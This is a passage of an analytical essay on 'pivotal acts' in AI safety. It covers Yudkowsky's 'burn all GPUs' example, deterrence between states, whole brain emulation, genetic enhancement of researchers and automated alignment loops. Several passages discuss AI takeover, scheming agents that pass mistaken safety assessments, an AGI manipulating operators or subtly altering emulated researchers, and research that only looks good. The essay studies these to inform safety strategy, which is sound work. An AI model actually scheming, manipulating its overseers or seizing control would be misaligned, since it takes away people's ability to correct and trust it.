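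A commenter on the exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky suggested withholding information instead. Developers would teach the AI little more than physics and chemistry, then test its designs in simulations and isolated environments. This is more practical, because developers already choose what data to train on. The AI might still infer some of what they left out, as Bob feared in the dialogue about the provability oracle, but it would probably know much less about people than a system trained on the internet.

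But an AI's ignorance can also be dangerous. An AI that knows nothing about people can't take care not to run them over. One that concentrates on building something in a small space and ignores everything outside might release a devastating amount of heat. Supporters reply that people can watch for waste heat because it doesn't result from a plan to evade them, and that the factory could be in Antarctica. I think they are right that accidents are easier to guard against than a hostile plan. But the product of a pivotal task eventually has to leave Antarctica, and somebody who understands people then has to decide how to use it.

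The commenter who told the story about the robot would rather have AI learn nearly all of these restrictions than have researchers define them. If users would reject a plan with huge side effects, an AI trained on their judgments should learn to avoid such plans. Hand-written rules also have a poor record in AI compared with learning. In his reply on Arbital, Yudkowsky worried that they might not be able to test who was right until it was too late. A toy system might learn the restrictions perfectly, but only because its tests resembled its training.

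The commenter's view has held up well for ordinary requests. If you ask a current language model how to paint a car pink, it won't suggest painting every car in the street, and nobody had to define "low impact" first. But language models learned this from text about things people do, and nobody has written about the normal, considerate way to use a nanofactory.

### Whether abilities come apart in practice

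Recent general models largely fit Yudkowsky's comparison. Operators who wanted only mathematical ability from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, would have got hacking ability as well. The model proved 99 percent of the theorems in Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formal mathematics. That September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it was the first model the company had placed at the "Critical" level for hacking ability.

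General models that are good at both mathematics and hacking are weaker evidence than they seem that one skill brings the other, because they learn from text and code on almost every subject. To test the link, developers would have to train a system on mathematics alone until it was very good, then measure how much extra training it needed to become a good hacker.

Specialized provers come closer to such a test. In October 2026, AlephProver solved every problem on ProofBench, as did three general models from Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research organization that also tracks the benchmark, describes it as 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, with a program that checks the proofs. Specialists also ranked first on the Lean leaderboard, which has harder problems, in June and November, although in November Humanfia's team of general models was two problems behind Axiom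 Prover.

A product built only for proofs can match or beat general models at proofs. But a specialized product may contain a general model, with extra software to direct the search. That model still has its other abilities, and the product's makers have just hidden them. Neither leaderboard tests what else a prover could do.

General knowledge also seems to help with mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, OpenAI's resolution of the Erdős unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, while a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. Most of the difference came from a deep result that the prose version could cite but the Lean version had to derive from first principles. A system trained only on formal proofs would lack much of what mathematicians have written in prose. It would have to learn to read to use that literature, which would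 already be a step towards generality.

Narrow systems aren't currently cheaper to use. Vals AI puts the cost of AlephProver, a narrow system, at $9.35 per problem, about seventeen times that of the general-purpose Claude Sonnet 5.5, which got the same score. Commercial pressure may therefore never produce the narrow systems that people attempting a pivotal act would want.

AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, is much better evidence that a system can be very good at one task while lacking other abilities. It is far better at this than any person, but it can't hold a conversation or deceive anyone. In 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that a superintelligence could solve protein folding on its way to nanotechnology, which some people doubted. He told Ngo that he couldn't have predicted that a system less generally intelligent than a person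 would do it by 2021.

Ngo then asked how protein folding differs from designing nanotechnology that assembles itself into something such as a computer. Yudkowsky thought their disagreement might depend partly on this question. He said that if the two challenges were the same in kind, people could maybe just use an AlphaFold 3, which would be as safe as AlphaFold 2, but he didn't believe they were the same. DeepMind released a real AlphaFold 3 in 2024, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and other molecules but doesn't design nanotechnology.

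Protein-folding systems could learn from the many protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, but there are no nanofactories to learn from. Designing one would also require making many parts work together and finding out what goes wrong when they don't, which puts the task well above data analysis on the scale.

People might still be able to break the design into pieces that each resemble protein folding and do the rest themselves, as Ngo's remark about human engineers filling the gaps suggests. But Yudkowsky expected that an AI would have to be noticeably better than people at nanoengineering as a whole before it could do anything pivotal. Neither AlphaFold nor Astra settles the question, because nobody has tried to build a nanofactory from predictions like AlphaFold's, and Astra was not trained narrowly.

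To find out whether a narrow system could do the task, a laboratory would have to build one from scratch, probably at considerable expense. If the laboratory waited until it had an AGI, its rivals would be perhaps six months behind, and the AGI it was already running might be able to do the task immediately.

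## Disabling the hardware of rival projects

The best-known task for such an AGI is to destroy everyone else's AI chips. Yudkowsky calls this "burn all GPUs", after the graphics processing units that most developers use to train AI. The idea is easy to understand because nobody can train an AGI without hardware.

Yudkowsky can deny that burning all GPUs is his plan only because he considers it a mild overestimate of what is needed. If nothing less would work, it would be the smallest pivotal act and therefore the right one, and he would have to advocate it. He has said that he can see an easier act, but he hasn't said publicly what it is. He thinks people would find any real candidate outrageous, so he uses an example that he can disown when they object. Outsiders can therefore examine only the example, and some of their objections may not apply to the act he has in mind.

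He rejects the example mainly because, as he told Ngo, machines released into the open world would be needlessly hard to align. They would have to pick out the right objects from billions of others without harming people or vital infrastructure. In an online discussion of the idea, one critic asked how the machines would recognize a computer. A rule to destroy anything above a certain computing power might need an exception for human brains, and it would miss a large job spread over many small computers. The critic didn't see why this would be much easier than solving alignment.

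### How much hardware, and for how long

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said that to succeed, the machines would have to melt all large collections of GPUs and then prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. This would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to lift the restriction.

Destroying hardware alone would delay rival projects for much less time. Suppose a project needs 10 percent of the world's present computing power to build an AGI, and better algorithms halve that requirement every year. If 1 percent of the hardware survives and one project obtains all of it, that project has enough after about 3.3 years. If only 0.1 percent survives, it has enough after about 6.6 years. Each further tenfold cut adds 3.3 years, but is presumably harder to achieve because the remaining chips are in smaller and more scattered machines. Even these figures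 assume that nobody manufactures new chips.

The harm to people also grows with the amount of hardware destroyed. A modern economy can't do without computers, which companies use to organize supply chains. Ordinary processors can do much of the work of GPUs, and engineers would try to design AI chips that the machines didn't recognize, so the machines might have to destroy many more kinds of chip. Another participant in the discussion replied that a team able to carry out the first step could also make whatever further moves it needed.

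That is probably true, but it makes the task open-ended. A task AGI is supposed to do bounded tasks, and policing every chip factory on Earth would never be finished. The operators would have to rely for years on an AI they had hoped to use once. They also couldn't safely abort the task if something went wrong, because the danger from other projects would then return.

### What governments would do

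One commenter expected the nearest authorities to arrest the team and confiscate its AGI as soon as the chips melted, unless a major government had backed the plan. The commenter expected the authorities to then force the team to use the AGI for their own purposes. Yudkowsky replied that machines able to find and melt GPUs could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to.

He couldn't explain well how a team would get into this position, even if it had solved alignment. He didn't expect the owners of any large AI laboratory, or their governments, to knowingly agree to a pivotal act. He found it somewhat easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. The commenter doubted that Singapore would be enough, because larger countries would be tempted to seize the AGI and would have a legal grievance about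 all the property it had destroyed. Someone else suggested that those countries might hesitate to threaten a country whose ally could melt anything it chose.

If the team has to threaten governments to survive, it is no longer using its AGI for one limited task. The team also has to decide which governments to threaten and what to do if they don't back down, and the AGI has to be safe for that work too. This is close to the plan to take over the world that many people wrongly take "pivotal act" to mean.

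Governments might also act before the team did. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect states that fear a rival's decisive lead to consider sabotage and even military attack. They think a project currently has no sure defence against either. They also doubt that a small lead would be enough to dominate. A developer might need to be many steps ahead, which is hard when a capable state can steal its models.

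In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that an adversary may be unsure whether AI can give anyone that much power, whether the United States will gain it, and whether the United States would use it against the adversary. Suppose an adversary puts these chances at 30, 50 and 40 percent, each assuming the ones before. It would then see a 6 percent chance of being threatened this way, and a modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war.

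Once a team has melted the world's AI chips, nobody can doubt that dominance is possible or that the team has it. The same adversary would now estimate the danger at 40 percent, so the act removes most of the uncertainty that had prevented conflict.

A promise of restraint might not help much. An aggressor would make the same promise while it was weak and break it once it was dominant, so the promise is credible only if the team would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from dominance. Even a sincere team might later change its mind or lose control to people who never made the promise. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hardest to make credible when one country is certain to be the only one to get the new powers, the case most like a successful pivotal act.

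Yudkowsky accepts that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes everything the team must do beforehand, and afterwards to keep the situation stable. The work afterwards therefore raises C_p, the capability that a pivotal act requires. An AI that could destroy the chips but couldn't protect its operators or help them decide what to do next would not be capable enough.

### Pressure inside the winning project

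Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals people should give a superintelligence, argues that removing every rival may still gain a project little time. In his scenario, a project uses several generations of a treatment to make its members more intelligent. The project then builds a limited AI that copies their minds into a computer, where they can think for as long as they like. This AI permanently removes the threat from other projects and keeps everyone calm and sane. It also guarantees that a superintelligence will pursue whatever goal the members choose. They can launch the superintelligence by majority vote, and a majority can take away the votes of members whose treatment has gone wrong.

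The newest and cleverest members then notice that the treatment has changed their values, and that they now care about something nobody else does. If the others find out, they can take away the newest members' votes, and so their say in the final design. The newest members therefore have a reason to press for an immediate launch with a popular goal in which nobody has yet found a serious flaw. They are probably persuasive, since the treatment favoured people who get things done. They can also truthfully say that waiting is dangerous, because the next generation's values might change too.

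The goal could still have an undiscovered flaw. Cederborg's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. That version gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and nobody noticed this for years. Cederborg adds that people who are good at making an AI pursue a chosen goal may be bad at judging the goal, just as engineers who can put a man on the Moon may be bad at predicting how that will affect society.

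The same pressure could arise without secrets or enhanced intelligence. Cederborg also imagines an ordinary population that needs a two-thirds majority to launch a superintelligence. If 70 percent favour a certain goal and their share falls by one percentage point a year, they have a little over three years to act, even with no rival project.

Cederborg doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. It only has to be plausible to counter the view that the winners are sure to have plenty of time to examine their goals later. Some of the pressure comes from the voting rules he chose. The members could, for example, have the limited AI refuse any launch for fifty years, but anyone who expected to lose influence in that time would oppose the rule, and a rule that nobody can repeal has its own dangers.

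John Wentworth objected to calling the limited AI's work a pivotal act because he thought a pivotal act had to provide ample time. Another participant pointed out that Arbital counts emulating human researchers as pivotal even though the emulations might fail to solve alignment, and Wentworth agreed. A team could therefore perform a pivotal act in the strict sense and still have very little time to decide what to do next.

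### Defending people without disabling anything

A team with an aligned AGI might prefer to protect people from whatever other developers built, rather than disable anyone's chips. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers this option in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites him among the writers who warn that AI could favour attackers over defenders, for instance by helping someone invent new biological weapons.

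One reason to expect this is what *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls the "many-to-one" problem. Defenders have to secure many weak points, but an attacker needs to find only one that they missed. If defenders independently secure each of a thousand weak points with 99.9 percent reliability, they still have about a 63 percent chance of missing at least one.

Caution puts the defender at a further disadvantage. A careful team restricts its AGI, has people check its plans, and asks governments for permission before doing anything drastic. It also rejects any defence that would seriously harm the people it is trying to protect. An out-of-control AGI has none of these constraints. If it needs a week to carry out an attack and the defenders need a month to approve a response, they may lose even if their own AGI is more capable. They could remove some of the checks, but then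 their AGI might get out of control too.

The defenders do have the advantage of being able to prepare before there is anyone to fight, and they may also have a head start, more hardware and the help of most other people. As Rendall and colleagues report, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence. Whether the defenders would succeed probably depends largely on the kind of attack. They can repair flaws in software before anyone exploits them, but they can't make a vaccine in advance against every possible disease. If even one kind of attack is both catastrophic and very hard to stop, the defenders have to prevent other people from building an AGI that might attempt it, and the obvious way is to disable their hardware.

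### Deterrence between states

Governments could threaten a rival's hardware without having an AGI of their own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the leading powers are already close to a standoff of this kind, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. In this standoff, if one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, the others will sabotage its project, because they would be in danger whether that state lost control of a superintelligence or kept it. The expectation of sabotage gives each state little reason to make such a bid.

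Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They and Hendrycks deny advocating attacks. They contrast their proposal with a pivotal act in which a possibly private group melts all GPUs, since states already have the means and a reason to threaten one another's projects. States could therefore make the threat without superhuman AI or a solution to alignment. But the threat would also deter a project that was preparing a pivotal act, because rivals would want to stop such a bid for dominance.

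*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a standoff of this kind is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Monitoring AI projects is difficult because inspectors can't count capabilities the way they count missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, including by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying. They also want states to agree in advance which projects are dangerous, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs ordinary AI services.

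The nuclear analogy is weakest on when to act. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. With AI, a government would have to strike first, before the rival project succeeded, and the target might look like an ordinary commercial project. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction probably wouldn't take the risk.

Rendall and colleagues add that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to avoid permanent subjection. The rivalry over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips,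 would make such a crisis more dangerous.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and the political scientist Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. A low likelihood of war weakens deterrence, because if states are unlikely to attack one another's AI projects, the threat to do so isn't very credible. Cyberattacks that reliably delayed a project without provoking a war would avoid this problem, but nobody knows whether they would work against a well-defended project.

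### Delay and an end to the danger

Even a credible threat has to keep working. If deterrence had a 3 percent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 54 percent chance of lasting twenty years. Rendall and colleagues argue similarly that countries behave as if nuclear deterrence will last forever, although it is almost certain to fail eventually.

The number of actors to deter would also grow as AGI required less hardware. Two superpowers with enormous data centres can watch each other, but not every company and small state that might one day have enough chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, which would help until such groups could build an AGI with the chips they already had.

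Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that AI will make countries richer and relations between them friendlier, until governments can develop a superintelligence together, slowly and under joint supervision. They admit that control would very probably fail if anyone let AI improve itself at full speed, and they don't claim to know how to align the resulting superintelligence. The standoff would only give researchers time to work on that.

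Yudkowsky's imaginary machines would stop every project at once, whether or not its owners believed in the danger, for as long as the machines kept working. A threat would leave the chips in place and work only while their owners feared it. It could still contribute to a pivotal outcome if governments used the delay to agree on lasting limits, or if researchers learned how to align a superintelligence before the threat failed.

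## Making human researchers faster or more intelligent

Researchers would need a shorter delay if they could think faster or were more intelligent. A pivotal act of this kind changes who works on alignment and how much thinking they can do before somebody builds an unaligned AGI. It needn't stop anyone from building an AGI.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Arbital's main example is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into a computer by whole brain emulation, which means simulating a particular human brain in enough detail that the simulation thinks as that person does. The AI can build nanotechnology, but its makers have restricted it from modelling human minds in much detail, presumably so that it can't work out how to manipulate people. Its operators ask for a device that scans brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI has to design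 the device without simulating a whole human brain as a test.

The copies think 10,000 times as fast as the originals, so the group does 500,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. If a rival laboratory is six months behind, each copy has 5,000 years to think before the rival catches up.

Half a million ordinary researchers could also do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a year, but they would probably achieve much less than the emulated researchers. If a solution takes twenty ideas, each of which builds on the one before and takes a year to find, the ordinary researchers would still need about twenty years. The emulated researchers would need about eighteen hours, and could then spend a few subjective centuries looking for mistakes.

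The speed helps only with thinking, however. To the emulated researchers, a month-long training run would seem to last more than 800 years. If ordinary researchers spend a share *s* of their time waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up, the research as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/10,000).

The factor is about 10 when *s* is 10 percent and about 99 when *s* is 1 percent. The researchers could reduce *s* by thinking longer before each experiment. But the example is much more convincing if alignment is mostly a theoretical problem, as MIRI's researchers long treated it, than if people have to learn about AI systems mostly by building them.

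The researchers would also have to stay sane. Nobody has lived much beyond 120 years, so 10,000 years of thought inside a computer would be far outside human experience. The operators could restart each researcher from the original scan after, say, fifty subjective years. A calendar year would then contain 200 careers, each starting with the notes from the one before. But every new copy would spend part of its career learning what the earlier ones had discovered, and in time the notes might take longer than fifty years to read.

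Hardware is a more definite obstacle. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post whose author worked on it with an AI model, estimates that emulations on current chips would run at no more than about five times human speed. Each step simulates a tenth of a millisecond, and thousands of chips must exchange results before the next step can begin. At 10,000 times human speed, each step would have to finish in ten nanoseconds, but a message takes about a hundred times that long to cross the network and return.

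The same post estimates that each emulation would occupy about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Fifty emulations would need a million chips, or about 1 percent of the AI computing power the author expects the world to have at the end of 2027. Running at five times human speed, they would do 250 researcher-years of work a year, which a laboratory could get far more cheaply by hiring 250 people.

These are rough estimates for today's hardware, and physics may allow much more. Nerve signals travel at most about 100 metres a second, roughly three million times slower than light, so a computer designed for the purpose might run a brain at 10,000 times normal speed. An AI that could build nanotechnology might be able to build such a computer. Without that computer, the example provides only fifty researchers who think fairly fast.

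Rob Bensinger of MIRI has suggested using emulations to watch other AI projects. He wanted an act that was less destructive than melting GPUs and that an AGI could more easily be aligned to perform. The AGI would build the emulations, and its operators would then run thousands of very fast copies of their best thinkers. The copies would follow AGI research around the world and intervene against particular projects before they became dangerous.

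A copy running at 10,000 times normal speed would experience about 27 years for each day in the outside world, so it would have plenty of time to plan each intervention. But thinking fast wouldn't reveal what is happening inside a secret laboratory, and the copies would still need people or machines to act for them. Governments might not tolerate the copies policing their laboratories. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum essay, warns that an uploaded person would be both very powerful and disconnected from humanity. That matters more for copies that intervene in the world than for fifty researchers who hand over a solution for other people to examine.

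### How far whole brain emulation has come

An emulation has to reproduce the causes of a person's behaviour as well as the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but when asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it doesn't.

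Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living brain, because the next steps destroy it. They preserve the brain chemically, slice it very thinly or make it swell, and image it in enough detail to show individual synapses, the connections between neurons. Software reconstructs the wiring from these images, and people correct its mistakes. Modellers then simulate the network and compare its behaviour with the recordings.

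The table lists the largest maps and simulations for four of the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues cover. The figures for the mouse simulation, which ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, come from SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*.

| Brain | Neurons | Largest map showing synapses | Largest simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | whole nervous system | all neurons, with simple movements |
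| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain | whole brain, with some feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³, about 120,000 neurons | nearly 10 million neurons of the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 mm³, about 16,000 cells | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

Laboratories routinely preserve small pieces of brain, but nobody has processed anything close to a whole human brain for imaging at this resolution. The human sample in the table is about 0.00007 percent of a brain, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, scanning a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. But in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons thinks that better microscopy, coloured protein labels and AI that traces neurons have made it possible to map a whole mouse brain in about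 five years for $100 million.

In *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) present a new map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. AI did most of the reconstruction. The map contains more than 300 million connections, according to IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. People still have to correct errors, which took experts over 3.5 hours per neuron in the human sample. At that rate, correcting a map of a whole human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, would take about 300 billion hours. The cost per finished neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent fish projects, but even at $100 per neuron, a whole human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

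The human brain simulation is less advanced than it sounds. Researchers at Fudan University ran it on about 14,000 GPUs, at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Schons explains that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan that was far too coarse to show single cells. The scan was of one author's brain, but there is no reason to expect the simulation to have that author's memories. It would also have to run roughly a million times faster to match Arbital's example.

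Learning may be harder to reproduce than wiring. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that most simulations keep the strength of each synapse fixed, so they can't form new memories and might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Nobody knows in enough detail how synapses change over hours and days. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for these changes might have altered emotions and personality, like a person on long-term medication, and the author thinks it quite possible that an uploaded person would be effectively drunk or insane. Some errors might take years of the emulation's life to appear, and the AI in Arbital's example can't look for them by running a human brain as a test.

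Scientists have had the roundworm's complete neural wiring diagram for nearly forty years, yet nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. One researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of whole animals as they behave.

Stanford plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether it would be useful or feasible. Such a model might be closer to the diary imitation than to an emulation. Schons expects a human emulation within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate.

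### Brain-like AI before emulation

The knowledge needed for emulation could also help someone build the unaligned, brain-like AI that Arbital lists as a catastrophe. Developers could probably build that AI first, because it would require only the general rules by which brains learn, while an emulation also requires the exact wiring of one person's brain.

Schons hopes that researchers will study whole brain emulations to find nature's solutions to computational problems, then use those solutions elsewhere. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* concludes that the research is likely to do more harm than good, even though its author regards an emulation as a more or less aligned AGI.

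*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* rates this risk lower, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress. It estimates that spending another $100 million on emulation would bring AGI closer by only about a day. This is reassuring as long as developers continue with their present methods. A long government halt on ordinary AI development would give emulation time to mature, but it might also make brain research the quickest remaining route to AGI.

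### Raising human intelligence

Enhancing researchers biologically doesn't require copying a mind. It would be pivotal in Arbital's sense only if it made the best enhanced people clearly smarter than anyone alive today.

Parents using in vitro fertilization can already choose among their embryos by polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. The Genetic Literacy Project accepts that parents could select for IQ this way today, but calls editing embryos for IQ a fantasy for the foreseeable future. Enthusiasts estimate that selecting an embryo this way adds about six IQ points.

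A simple calculation shows why the gain is so small. Suppose the score accounts for a share *R*² of the variation in IQ. The expected gain from picking the best of *n* embryos is then roughly

15 × √(*R*²/2) × *m*(*n*),

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and *m*(*n*) is how many standard deviations the best of *n* random draws lies above the average. The formula halves *R*² because siblings have only about half as much genetic variation among them as the general population. A typical IVF cycle produces about five embryos, according to *Superbabies putting the pieces together*, and *m*(5) is about 1.16. With *R*² at 10 percent, the gain is about four points. Even a hundred embryos would give only about eight.

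Iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman described in 2009, could in theory achieve much more. Researchers would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. They could fit several generations of selection into a fraction of one childhood and raise a trait by several standard deviations. The main obstacle, according to the encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection*, is that eggs and sperm are difficult to make from embryonic stem cells.

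*How to Make Superbabies* proposes large-scale heritable gene editing instead. Scientists would make many changes in a stem cell and then turn the cell into an embryo, but neither step is ready. They would also need to know which variants affect intelligence, because a polygenic score can predict well using variants that merely tend to accompany the real causes. One commenter asked whether the variants' effects add up. Two individually helpful variants might be harmful together, and no living person has anything like the combinations the editors would aim for.

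Gene editing in adults would produce results much sooner if it worked. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of this research, gives an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. A gain like that in people who are already brilliant would easily pass Arbital's test. But the editing machinery is hard to get into brain cells and damages DNA, and many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults. Benson-Tilsen therefore prefers to change genes before birth.

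A child conceived now would be unlikely to contribute to alignment research before the mid-2040s. Children from iterated selection or large-scale editing would start even later, because nobody can do either yet. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, whose company develops gene editing, took up adult enhancement in 2023, fearing that children wouldn't have time to grow up. Even this commenter thinks the people most likely to solve alignment are those working on it now.

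### Yudkowsky and Soares's support, and the objections

Yudkowsky has come to regard enhancement as one of humanity's best hopes. According to Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he sees it as a main way out, or perhaps the main one, once people have delayed AGI for some time. In 2023, Yudkowsky said that making people smarter has a chance of going right, whereas making an extremely smart AI realistically doesn't. He doubted there would be time for genetically engineered children. If he could dictate the laws on AI, he would make an exception for systems that work only on biology and haven't been trained on internet text. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, has a page called *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, with a reading list on embryo selection, gene editing and adult enhancement.

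Benson-Tilsen defends enhancement with a reversal test, a form of argument Bostrom developed. Making people less intelligent presumably wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest. So making people more intelligent probably reduces the risk.

It is doubtful that making researchers more intelligent would by itself reduce the risk, because enhancement would help AI developers as well as alignment researchers. If everyone who works on AI became less intelligent, AGI would arrive later, and humanity might be safer. Enhancement would reduce the risk mainly if the more intelligent people were also better at seeing the danger, or if a halt on AI development kept them from building AGI before they had solved alignment.

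Enhanced children would also choose their own careers. If a programme produced a thousand of them and 5 percent went into alignment research, the field would gain fifty researchers, but some of the others might join AI companies. The programme's backers would be tempted to press the children into alignment, though no child agreed to be born for that purpose or to risk the side effects. Critics of embryo selection also call it eugenics and object that it treats some kinds of life as not worth living. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen describes the technology as a way to give parents choices and considers it morally good. This argument supports its use by ordinary parents better than it supports a project to breed alignment researchers.

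Adults could at least consent to an experimental treatment. But even small chemical changes in the brain can alter personality, and a treatment strong enough to produce unprecedented intelligence might change what people care about, as in Cederborg's scenario. Emulation raises further ethical problems, since the scan kills the original, at least temporarily, and a faulty emulation might suffer. Fifty volunteers could also agree to be uploaded without knowing what a thousand years as an emulation would be like.

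### What has to come first

The AGI that builds the emulations must be aligned well enough for that task before the emulated researchers have done any work on alignment. An unaligned AGI could alter the researchers slightly so that they overlooked a certain kind of mistake, and they might then spend 10,000 years refining a flawed solution. The operators would have trouble noticing a change that the researchers couldn't notice themselves. One advantage of the task is that the AGI needn't know what future people want, since the researchers can think about that later.

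The AGI would also have to work quickly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even a superintelligence would need at least about six months to produce an emulation, and probably more than a year, because it would have to grow neurons for experiments, test the method on mice and process a human brain. A laboratory with a six-month lead would lose it before the first emulated researcher was running, unless nanotechnology provided a much faster method or the AGI also held back the laboratory's rivals.

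Biological enhancement doesn't require an AGI, but it requires a much longer delay. Suppose a halt to AI development has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year. It would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, which might be enough time to develop a treatment for adults, and about a 28 percent chance of lasting twenty-five years, which would give enhanced children time to grow up.

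Faster research improves these odds less than one might hope. The author of the same post considers a halt that collapses at a constant rate *h* while people work on a project that takes a time *T*. Finishing the project earlier by a small amount Δ raises the chance of finishing before the collapse by about

*h*Δe^(−*hT*).

This is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, meaning the halt lasts on average as long as the project takes. If enhanced children would be ready in twenty-five years, getting them two years sooner would add at most about three percentage points. Extending the halt would help much more, but people no more intelligent than today's would have to do it.

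## Having AI solve the alignment problem

AI could also do the alignment research itself, without anyone having to copy or enhance a human brain. Early in his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo proposed discussing a pivotal act in which AI makes progress on alignment faster than people can. This is the candidate closest to what AI companies plan. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls it a leading proposal for aligning a superintelligence, but says it could end in catastrophe.

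Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could align an AI well enough to have it solve the alignment problem should first use a lower level of alignment on some other pivotal act. He considers alignment research more dangerous than engineering nanosystems because it involves AI code and human psychology. An AI that can write AI code might build a successor or improve itself, and one that understands people in great detail could manipulate its operators.

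Ngo thought alignment research was a safer task for an AI because it would only involve solving intellectual problems. Yudkowsky objected much as he did to AI that only writes plans. Ngo also expected a large gap between human intelligence and the level at which an AI would decide to take over. If he was right, AI could help solve alignment before reaching that level.

Companies have since trained general models on both subjects that Yudkowsky considered dangerous, because customers want help with programming and with dealing with people. Keeping these models away from alignment research wouldn't remove what they have learned about either subject. His ranking is now mainly an argument against making the models much more capable in the hope that they will then solve alignment.

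### The loop

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, describe the plan as a series of AI agents. The developers start with Agent 0, which they have established isn't scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to align Agent 1, which is somewhat more capable. The developers then use all the evidence to estimate how likely Agent 1 is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, they deploy Agent 1, and it joins the work on Agent 2.

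At first, the agents write code and run experiments, while people choose what to measure and decide what the results mean. Later, the agents also invent measures and research directions, and they increasingly write the safety assessments. People end up in a role like that of a funder reading research reports.

This approach is attractive because no agent has to align anything much more capable than itself. If the steps are small enough, the loop could in principle align a superintelligence that people could not have aligned directly.

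The loop can fail openly if nobody finds a way to align the next agent, but the developers would at least know that they should stop. It would be worse if everybody believed a mistaken assessment that an agent was aligned, because the developers would deploy a scheming agent and put it to work on its own successor. If each assessment independently has a 97 percent chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 74 percent.

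### Research that only looks good

The weak step in this plan is telling good alignment research from research that only looks good. Yudkowsky doubts that people can do this reliably even with human science. He told Ngo that institutions can produce many papers made of rearranged scientific sentences without making progress. Ngo pointed out that, on this view, an AI might write well-reviewed papers without being able to do science.

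Some alignment research can be tested directly. To check whether a new training method makes a model less inclined to flatter people, researchers can count how often it agrees with a user's false belief before and after training. They have no such test for whether a model that behaves honestly in experiments would still do so when it could seize power, because giving it a real chance to seize power would be too dangerous. They have to study substitute situations and judge what the results imply.

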